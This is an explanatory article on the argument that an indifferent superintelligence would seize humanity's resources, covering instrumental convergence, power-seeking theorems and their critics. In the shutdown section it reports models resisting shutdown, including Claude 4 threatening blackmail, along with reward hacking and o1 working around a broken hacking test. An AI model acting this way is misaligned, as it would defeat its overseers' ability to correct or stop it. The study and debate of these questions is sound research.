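# Would a powerful AI have a reason to spare the resources humans live on?

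## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some researchers argue that a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), with almost any goal, would take for its own use the matter, land and sunlight that keep people alive. The most quoted statement of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

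In his scenario, an AI learns to build machines that assemble things atom by atom, and can then rearrange the matter of the whole solar system to suit its goal. Whether anyone survives depends on whether the AI gives any weight to what happens to living things when it chooses an arrangement. If it gives none, people die in the course of the work, even if the AI has no grievance against them. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares this to motorway builders who do not hesitate over an anthill on the route, though they have nothing against ants.

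Read literally, Yudkowsky's sentence is about human bodies, which would supply an AI with little material. All living people together weigh under half a billion tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. The wider reading, which includes the resources humans use, matters more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) says that a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) would take humans if they consist of useful resources, and would take the resources humans use if it wants those too. People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, so an AI could kill everyone by taking these, without using their bodies. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), proponents expect this to happen sooner or later, because most goals require abundant energy and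 computing infrastructure.

The argument dates back to at least 1999. In March of that year, Billy Brown wrote in an email discussion that he could not see a vastly advanced AI being concerned about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1999) asked why not, in a reply headed *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He wrote that if the AI is better off with these atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless people had been wise enough to make sure that the AI was ethical. Much of the argument depends on the words "however slightly", because an agent that places no value on people needs only a tiny advantage to act against them.

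### Minsky's machine and the paperclip maximiser

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined an AI whose task is to prove a mathematical conjecture, usually the Riemann hypothesis. In the version retold in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the machine turns the entire Earth into computing resources because that gives it the best chance of finding a proof. Any resources it left to humans would lower that chance. The story has no single authoritative version. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and in its version the machine converts the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

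The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, now has a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found one with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Finding the proof did not involve turning any part of the Earth into computronium, or matter used for computing.

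That outcome hardly tests Minsky's story, which concerns a machine whose only goal is the proof and which has the power to take over a planet. Yudkowsky took the news as a warning about power. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade, by a process that might be carried further. Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but also that skill at mathematics and coding may not carry over to much else.

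The other famous example is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2003) introduced it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to show that an AI need not have humanlike motives. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a single, arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. In the story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir no strong feelings.

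Yudkowsky later restated the same example in economic terms, in an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published on his blog. For a paperclip maximiser, leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever it gives up by not putting a thing to its best other use, in this case some number of paperclips. Caplan accepted this conclusion, though he rejected most of Yudkowsky's others.

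### The terms of the argument

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value to an agent if it helps the agent get something else. A mother who takes a night job to pay for her daughter's schooling places final value on her daughter's welfare and instrumental value on the wages and the bus that gets her to work.

In this debate, an AI "wants" something if it steers events towards a certain result. In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict where the car will end up even though he cannot predict the turns. A system can steer events this way whether or not it has feelings, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the idea that an AI would have to be conscious to be a threat as a common misconception.

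An agent is indifferent to humans if its final values do not depend at all on what happens to them. The motorway builders are indifferent to the ants in this sense. An indifferent agent could know exactly what humans want, and it might treat them well as long as doing so served its goals. A dairy farmer who cared nothing for cows would still feed them to get their milk.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Knowing that an AI is intelligent therefore tells you little about what it wants, and it might not share the motives that most people have in common. In his draft, Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds with the whole human species in one tiny circle, and wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. A companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals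 would find the same means useful, including survival and resources.

Takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power against their makers' intentions. The nearest human case is a palace guard that deposes the king who pays it. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) explains why takeover would appeal to an AI whose abilities are at least roughly as broad as a human's. Once it dominated humanity, it could pursue whatever final goal it had without interference, whether or not humans liked that goal.

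Disempowerment is a wider term, meaning that humans lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. A man whose guardian makes every decision for him has lost control of his life, even if he eats well and lives long. A takeover disempowers humanity by definition. The argument about resources is meant to answer whether it also kills people.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises, the reasoning runs as follows.

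1. The AI's final values do not include humans.
2. More resources serve its goals.
3. Taking the resources that humans use yields a net gain, meaning that what the AI gets from them exceeds what the taking costs it.
4. No practical reason to spare humans outweighs that gain.
5. The AI has the power to take the resources.

Therefore humans lose what they live on.

A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *V* be the worth to the AI of the resources, *C* the cost of taking them, *K* the practical benefit of leaving humans in possession, and *F* the final value the AI places on humans. An AI with the power to take the resources does so when

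*V* − *C* > *K* + *F*.

The first premise sets *F* at zero, the second makes *V* positive, and the third makes *V* larger than *C*. A scrap dealer likewise leaves buried cable in the ground when digging it up would cost more than the copper would fetch. If *K* is also zero, any net gain is enough, which is what Bostrom means by "however slightly". A critic can object that the AI would leave humans what they live on if taking it were difficult enough, if people were useful enough, or if the AI cared about them enough.

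Premise 5 does not establish the conclusion without the others. In his draft, Yudkowsky called the mistake of assuming that it does the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that the superintelligence would want one. He applied this to his own side of the debate. The step from "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity" to "a powerful AI would" leaves out the motive, which premises 1 to 4 are meant to supply.

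The premise about the AI's values most needs support from outside the argument. The orthogonality thesis implies that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Caplan objected on this ground, calling it a flimsy reason to worry that AIs are "not automatically nice", since no creature or species is, humans included. He wrote that for the conclusion to follow, Yudkowsky would need to say that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose.

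One way to close the gap is to count possible goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, that end with a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human welfare) eliminating humanity. The middle step is that most possible goals have "no place for humans". But developers train their systems with particular results in mind rather than drawing goals at random, so the share of possible goals that leave humans out is weak evidence by itself about the goals that training produces. Yudkowsky himself advised against generalising over all possible minds. He now goes further than counting goals. He and Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintain in its online supplement, *Its Favorite Things*, that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".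 This is a prediction about real systems, and other researchers dispute it.

The argument applies only if AI systems take over and are indifferent to humans. It includes no estimate of how likely either condition is. Someone who thinks takeover very unlikely can accept every step, and so can someone who expects developers to succeed in making AI care about people. An AI that was cruel, or fond of humans, would need a different analysis. The argument also doesn't cover every motive an indifferent AI might have for killing people. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), for instance, considers an AI that kills people to prevent them from opposing it, which it might do even if it had no use for anything they own.

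### Three meanings of "no a priori reason"

Writers sometimes summarise all this by saying that no a priori reason favours humans, meaning no reason that holds before we know anything about the particular AI. The statement can mean three things, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The claim can mean that intelligence does not guarantee concern for humans. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to surpass people in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he said its designers would choose its original motives. On this view an AI could know what is right without caring about it, as a historian can know the rules of a religion she does not practise. Reflection would not make it care either, because, Bostrom argued, an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal and so will not rationally give up its top goal for another. He meant this as reassurance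 that a friendly AI would stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal of making paperclips. Moral internalism is the opposing view that anyone who sincerely accepts a moral truth is moved by it to some degree. In the list he gave Caplan, Yudkowsky included the falsity of moral internalism in the orthogonality thesis. Philosophers still debate the point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2024 article by Leonard Dung whose title asks whether superintelligence is necessarily moral.

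The statement can also mean that using a resource now gives humans no claim to it that an indifferent agent would recognise. A farmer's neighbour leaves the farmer's field alone because the law protects it, because he wants his own field left alone in return, and perhaps because he thinks stealing is wrong. After a takeover, no law binds the AI, no human can retaliate, and an indifferent agent has no scruples about stealing from humans. People's presence on the land then matters to it only if it makes the land harder to take or more useful to leave. Some critics reply that human survival is the default, and that the AI would need a reason to take the resources.

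The statement can also be an ethical one, meaning that impartial morality does not rank humans first. An impartial view gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Such a view counts human interests, but being human does not by itself give anyone priority in the use of a planet's sunlight. Bostrom thought that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should have a significant share in what a superintelligence could give. This reading concerns an AI that tries to do right, since a paperclip maximiser would ignore impartial ethics just as it would ignore property law.

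## Why agents with different goals might all want more resources

Premise 2 of the argument is that more resources serve the AI's goals. Since nobody knows what a future AI will want, the premise has to hold for very different goals. It obviously holds for a paperclip maximiser, which needs steel, but less obviously for a machine that plays chess or one that looks after a cathedral.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

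The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known answer in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, keep their goals from changing, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless specifically counteracted" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*). A drive in this sense need not involve any urge or feeling. Programmers could remove a drive, but they would have to anticipate it.

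Every action takes matter and energy, so an AI that controls more of both can do more towards its goal, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. Omohundro's usual example was a robot that only wants to play good chess. More processors would let it look further ahead, and it could use money to buy processors, chess books and lessons. Once it learnt about banks, he thought, it would readily rob people at cash machines.

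Suppose a second machine has a very different goal, to keep Chartres Cathedral standing for as long as possible. It makes nothing and has little to calculate, but it would want stone and lead for repairs, and pumps in case of fire. Over a long enough time, it would want the means to deflect an asteroid, and eventually to shield the building as the Sun slowly grows hotter. The thousandth fire pump does far less good than the first, but it still does some, so the worth of further resources, *V*, shrinks without reaching zero. Both machines would therefore want to own the same quarry, even though they would use it differently.

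*rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement of the theory, adds that such a system would move resources between its parts until one more unit did the same amount of good in each. A chess robot with idle processors and a full memory would trade processors for memory. A system that follows this rule can use many kinds of surplus, but the rule also implies that the system has no reason to acquire another unit when it would do no good in any part.

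Bostrom gave the idea its usual wording in 2012. He claimed that certain things would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, unchanged goals, sharper thinking, better technology and resources. Two years later he wrote that even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

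### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the inference in the middle of Bostrom's thesis. He separates three claims that people tend to treat as one.

Goal Realization is the claim that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to such an extent that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The fear of power-seeking AI depends on this third claim. Thorstad finds that many statements of instrumental convergence contain only Goal Realization and assume that the other two claims follow.

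Goal Realization does not imply that an agent will pursue more resources, because it concerns goals taken one at a time, and an agent can have many goals and refuse to sacrifice all the others to one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad (2026) makes the point more formally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. What serves one goal need not serve an agent's goals as a whole, and to find out whether it does, you have to know what all the goals are and how much each counts.

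Even when resources would be very valuable to an agent (*V*), what it must give up to get them (*C*) can matter more to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit differ in how far agents go to get what they want. Thorstad, for example, very much hopes to receive his monthly salary. Far fewer people seek great power at serious expense to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

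The bank robbery example depends on scruples about other people, which *F* measures. Premise 1 sets *F* at zero, as in the case of the chess robot at the cash machine, so the argument still holds for an AI that really is indifferent. But premise 2 doesn't support premise 1, because the usefulness of resources is no evidence that an AI will lack the values that would hold it back. Some of those values might have nothing to do with humans, since an AI that cared about undisturbed rock formations, for example, would leave much of the Earth alone.

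*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds another gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for something to be useful for a goal, or to promote it. The paper maintains that the existing accounts, including the view that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, do not support the conclusion that a powerful AI would be dangerous.

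### Whether misalignment fills the gap

One defense of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents, and that such agents would probably pursue certain things far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that the term "misaligned" is too broad, since a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or could easily achieve enough of some other goal to outweigh it.

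Supporters point to cases where training went wrong. In reward misspecification, developers reward something that differs from what they want. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learnt to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that works in training but fails in new situations. An agent that had learnt to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen to some degree, but notes that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, and he expects misgeneralisation to decrease as systems encounter a broader range of situations.

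As evidence, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The main problem with this evidence is that the question tests what a model says about an imaginary case, and a system can describe the right action and then take another. The model's age is a smaller problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Thorstad calls it far from the best model, but a newer one would very likely refuse as well.

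The shutdown paper draws on experiments with newer models. In one, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would switch them off. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided being switched off between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the figure to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply, resistance disappeared. Thorstad takes this to mean that clear requests mostly work, which is a fair reading of the maths test but doesn't fit the blackmail well. Both experiments concern resistance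 to shutdown, and an AI that resists shutdown may still not seek resources.

### What Turner's theorem proves

Several researchers have tried to replace such arguments with proofs. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a simple model of choice over time. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and its actions move it from one to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

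They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability, starting there, to get whatever it might turn out to want:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over *R* of [*B*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a reward function and *B*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in *s* can collect under *R*. The formula leaves out the reward for *s* itself because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

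Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave the shutdown state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states picks the better one and averages 2/3. With 99 states to choose from, it would average 99/100. An agent with more options therefore has more power to get reward, whatever its goal is.

The theorem is about which option an agent should choose. In the paper's main example, the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that offers everything the left room does and a little more. The best choice depends on the goal, so Turner and colleagues vary the goal by reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad works through a case in which shutdown is worth 3, the two inner states of the left room are worth 2 each, and those of the right room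 are worth 1 each. The agent shuts itself down, but if the 3 is swapped with one of the right room's 1s, it goes right.

Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever goal you start from, at least as many shuffles of it favour the side with more options as the side with fewer. The paper uses "most" only in this sense, so a tie counts. The result requires the side with more options to contain a copy of the other side, once the states are relabelled. They prove a similar result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because it is a single state with no way out and there are other states they could end up in.

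*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the minimum share of shuffles that favor avoiding shutdown in this example from half to three-quarters. The agent can settle permanently in four of the states, including shutdown, and if all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best of the four in only a quarter of the shuffles. In the video game Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible endings, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice.

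Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others. Their proofs are not about resources and cover only optimal behaviour in finite models, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had earlier built a model that included resources.

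Thorstad thinks avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over. Power here means the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent might seek it in order to save the whales. He also doubts that we learn much by counting states. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The theorem implies that most shuffles would favour entering Dreamland. Then either the danger has an easy fix, or a clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and treat them as one, in which case the number of states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.

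Thorstad's other objection is to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a villain, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime but doesn't make him any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. Like the counting argument for premise 1, the theorem describes possible goals but doesn't show which of them training produces.

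### Drawing a goal at random

Gallow asks what would follow if an AI's goals were effectively random, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He makes three assumptions about the probabilities of her possible desires. First, nobody has reason to expect her to like one possible world more than another. Second, she is as likely to value a world above the average by any given amount as below it by that amount. Third, learning how she values some worlds reveals nothing about how she values the rest. He then proves that for any two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, so she is as likely to prefer leaving resources alone as gathering them.

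The apparent contradiction with Turner's theorem arises because Gallow lets Sia have desires about what she does as well as about what results. He thinks real agents face choices of that kind. If Sia most wants to calculate the digits of π, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose people's atoms.

Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more than two options or several steps ahead of her. With some further assumptions, random desires make her more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve those desires, or lead to more choices later. To illustrate the bias towards more choices, suppose a game offers a different prize each day, and Sia can either take the prize and end the game or wait. Only one of her possible plans is to take today's prize, and all the others start with waiting, so she will very probably wait. Gallow denies that this amounts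 to a bias towards resources, or even towards survival. Suppose Sia can either play safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she lives. The same bias makes her likely to choose the roulette.

A supporter of instrumental convergence can use the waiting game to argue the opposite. A random goal is equally likely to favour either of two complete plans. But if a thousand plans begin with gathering energy and ten do not, and the plans are otherwise alike, a random goal will probably favour one of the thousand. The disagreement is then about what share of the plans open to a real superintelligence begin with gathering energy, and no assumption about its desires can settle that. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow asked any critics who objected to his probability distribution over desires to say which one they would use instead.

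In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of goals and gets a mixed answer. He requires that shuffling a goal doesn't change its probability, that no range of goals has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose among, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

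If one position offers every lottery (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities) that another does, and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the richer position. If the richer position extends the poorer one's options in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will even accept some risk to get it. Having more money, energy or computing power fits that description to the extent that these resources help with any goal, which Tarsney admits takes "quite a bit of idealization".

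Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining some options usually means losing others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An easy-to-please agent, content with all but one outcome, is sure of a good result with the veto but has only a 5/6 chance with the boost. A hard-to-please agent, content with only one outcome, has a 1/2 chance with the boost but only 1/3 with the veto. We therefore can't say which a random agent would choose without knowing how hard such agents usually are to please.

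Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that agents pursue power by default, but that the idea may not predict much. It predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That would tempt most agents unless they were already doing very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. The idea may predict little in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Under premise 5, the AI has enough power to take what humans live on, so the argument concerns the kind of case where Tarsney's results are most informative.

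One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by asking. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. This does not work for farmland, because a field cannot grow wheat with a data centre on it.

### Agents that would stop

These results concern agents that always prefer a better outcome, however small the improvement. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, like a house-hunter who rents the first flat with two bedrooms near a station. If a satisficing AI needs a 99 per cent chance of making a million paperclips, an ordinary factory is enough, so the AI doesn't need a whole planet's resources.

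Other agents might stop acquiring resources because their goals are small or local. Gallow describes a Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for her to hoard resources or invent technology, because that would delay your milk. She holds back more because she is in a hurry than because her goal is small. An AI that wanted exactly a thousand paperclips, with no deadline, could always count them again, build a better counting machine and guard the warehouse. Each step uses resources but slightly raises the AI's chance of success, so it has a reason to take each one if it wants the highest possible chance.

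A mixture of values might also hold an agent back. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that stories of convergence depend on a single goal that settles every decision. Living things have many values, which matter more or less depending on the circumstances, and each limits the extremes of the others. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint but, when less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen thinks language models have picked up a similar mixture from human writing, and he puts the chance that one would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory at zero. He adds that an AI trying to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would never finish listing them, since it would have to include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

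The objection about the endless list is weak, because people and companies acquire a great deal of money and power without listing every obstacle first. The point about competing values is stronger, but those values protect people only if at least one of them favours people or something people need. Without such a value, even an AI with fifty values would look for a compromise only among its own uses for the farmland.

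### Training for persistence

Yudkowsky does not expect easygoing AIs to last. He argued in 2024 that companies want systems that solve hard problems, and that persistence helps solve them. His example was OpenAI's o1, a model from that year. Its training reinforced chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught it to notice mistakes, back up and try another route. In a hacking test, the software that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way to start it and made it print the secret o1 was meant to steal. Yudkowsky compared this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without any passion for chess. You could build a version that let its opponent keep a pawn or two once it was sure of winning, but that version would be no simpler.

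He also argues that a satisficer, an AI that settles for a good enough result, might build a maximiser, because that is one way to get such a result. In his view, one contented AI wouldn't protect anybody either. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, he wrote, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that if training gives an AI a hundred odd goals, at least one will probably involve enough of the outside world that a little more energy always helps.

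The commercial point is hard to dispute, since a company that sells problem-solving will keep the models that solve problems. The other points are less secure. A satisficer has no more reason to build a maximiser than to choose any other adequate plan, so the argument shows only that it might build one. And o1's persistence doesn't show that an agent would want more once its task is done, because o1's task was finished when it had the secret.

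Suppose that hundreds of AI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into another organisation's systems to find out how the test would score them. In Thorstad's terms that would be Goal Pursuit, since knowing the scoring would help an agent whatever the test asked of it. It would be much weaker evidence that agents would seek land and energy, because they would be after information, which its owner still has after someone else reads it. Their motive would also end with the test, so it would give them no reason to keep acquiring things afterwards.

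## A mathematical model of an agent indifferent to the place where humans live

An AI with a use for more resources could still look for them away from the Earth. Space holds far more matter and energy than people use, and the physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that powerful machines would leave humanity alone for that reason. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model for checking arguments like his. Turner's later theorem concerns agents that keep their options open, whereas this model includes resources and a place the agent cares nothing about.

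### Regions, resources and plans

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At every time step, each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent takes an action *a*ᵢ there, which may be to do nothing. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action there.

Suppose the machine that looks after Chartres Cathedral acts in three regions: the cathedral, a quarry and a village. At each step, it can allocate any amount of its pool of resources among them. Some actions require resources, as mending a vault requires stone, and others supply them. If the machine allocates the resources *R*ᵢ to region *i* and takes action *a*ᵢ there, it gets back the set *N*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ). Its next pool consists of everything it gets back and everything it didn't allocate. The regions affect one another only through this pool, as when stone from the quarry goes into the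 cathedral wall.

The resources in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model include technologies as well as materials. A technology lets the agent turn some resources into others. The model represents space travel by giving the agent no influence over a distant region until it has obtained and spent whatever it needs to get there.

The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Each region has its own score, and the total is their sum:

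*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The total score depends only on the final state. A plan (Benson-Tilsen and Soares call it a strategy) lists what the agent does in every region at every step and which resources it uses. A plan is feasible if the agent always has the resources its next actions require. The agent follows a feasible plan with the highest total score, and if several tie, the model does not specify which one it picks.

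### Indifference and cheap lunches

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ has the same value in every state of the region. The cathedral machine is indifferent to the village if it scores a village full of people the same as a bare field. It then acts in the village only for the sake of the cathedral.

A null action brings back no new resources, so *N*ᵢ ⊆ *R*ᵢ. Null actions can still do a great deal of harm, such as knocking down a house and leaving the rubble. Picking up a coin in the street is a non-null action because the agent gains the coin.

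An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least what it put in (*N*ᵢ ⊇ *R*ᵢ). A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. For example, the machine might send a ladder to the village and get back the ladder and a sheet of lead from somebody's roof. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources, such as picking up lead lying in the road. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that plan leaves spare, so the machine can't send a ladder that a mason is using at the cathedral.

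Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a "cheap lunch" to making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to return what went into it.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the agent might act in a region *i* to which it is indifferent. If some cheap lunch in *i* is compatible with one of the agent's optimal plans, then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in *i*.

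To prove this, we start with an optimal plan that takes nothing from the village, and replace whatever the machine does there with the trip for the lead. The ladder always comes back, so the machine never has less to work with than before and can carry out the rest of its plan unchanged. The cathedral and the quarry end up the same as under the old plan, and the state of the village doesn't affect the score. The new plan therefore scores the same as the old one, so it is also optimal.

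The result is weak, because the agent could do equally well by following the old plan. But a free lunch is compatible with every plan, so if the region where humans live contains one, the theorem holds whatever the agent's goals are for the regions it cares about. To be sure that an indifferent agent would stay out of a region, you would at least have to show that the region contains no cheap lunch compatible with an optimal plan.

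For Theorem 2, let *u* be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from *i*. If a plan *b* for those regions would score more than *u*, and a compatible cheap lunch in *i* supplies the extra resources *b* needs, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in *i*.

The proof compares two totals. Because the agent is indifferent to region *i*, the region adds the same amount *q* to the score whatever happens there. If the agent takes the lunch and follows *b*, it scores *U*(*b*) + *q*. If it takes nothing from *i*, it scores at most *u* + *q*, which is less, so no plan that takes nothing from *i* can be optimal. The machine need not take the lead from the village, since some other use of the village might score higher. The same reasoning covers solar panels that run at a loss for a while, because it requires only a feasible plan that uses region *i*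 and ends with a higher score than any plan that doesn't.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let *D* be the most that the state of region *i* can change the agent's score. If *U*(*b*) is greater than *u* + *D*, every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in *i*. The proof considers the worst case, in which using the village leaves it in its lowest-scoring state and staying out would leave it in its highest-scoring one. The machine then loses *D* in the village but gains more than *D* at the cathedral.

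In the earlier notation for the five premises, *U*(*b*) − *u* corresponds to the net gain, *V* − *C*, and *D* is an upper limit on *F*, the final value the AI places on humans.

### A worked example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. To score the final state, the agent counts the 1s in each region and multiplies by that region's weight.

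In this example, humans live in region *h*, which is in state 0110 and has weight 0. Region *b* is in state 0000 and has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy from *b*. It can burn two bits and use the energy to flip the other two, so that *b* ends as XX11 and the score is 2. It can't do better, because each flip takes a unit of energy, and getting that unit uses up another bit of *b*.

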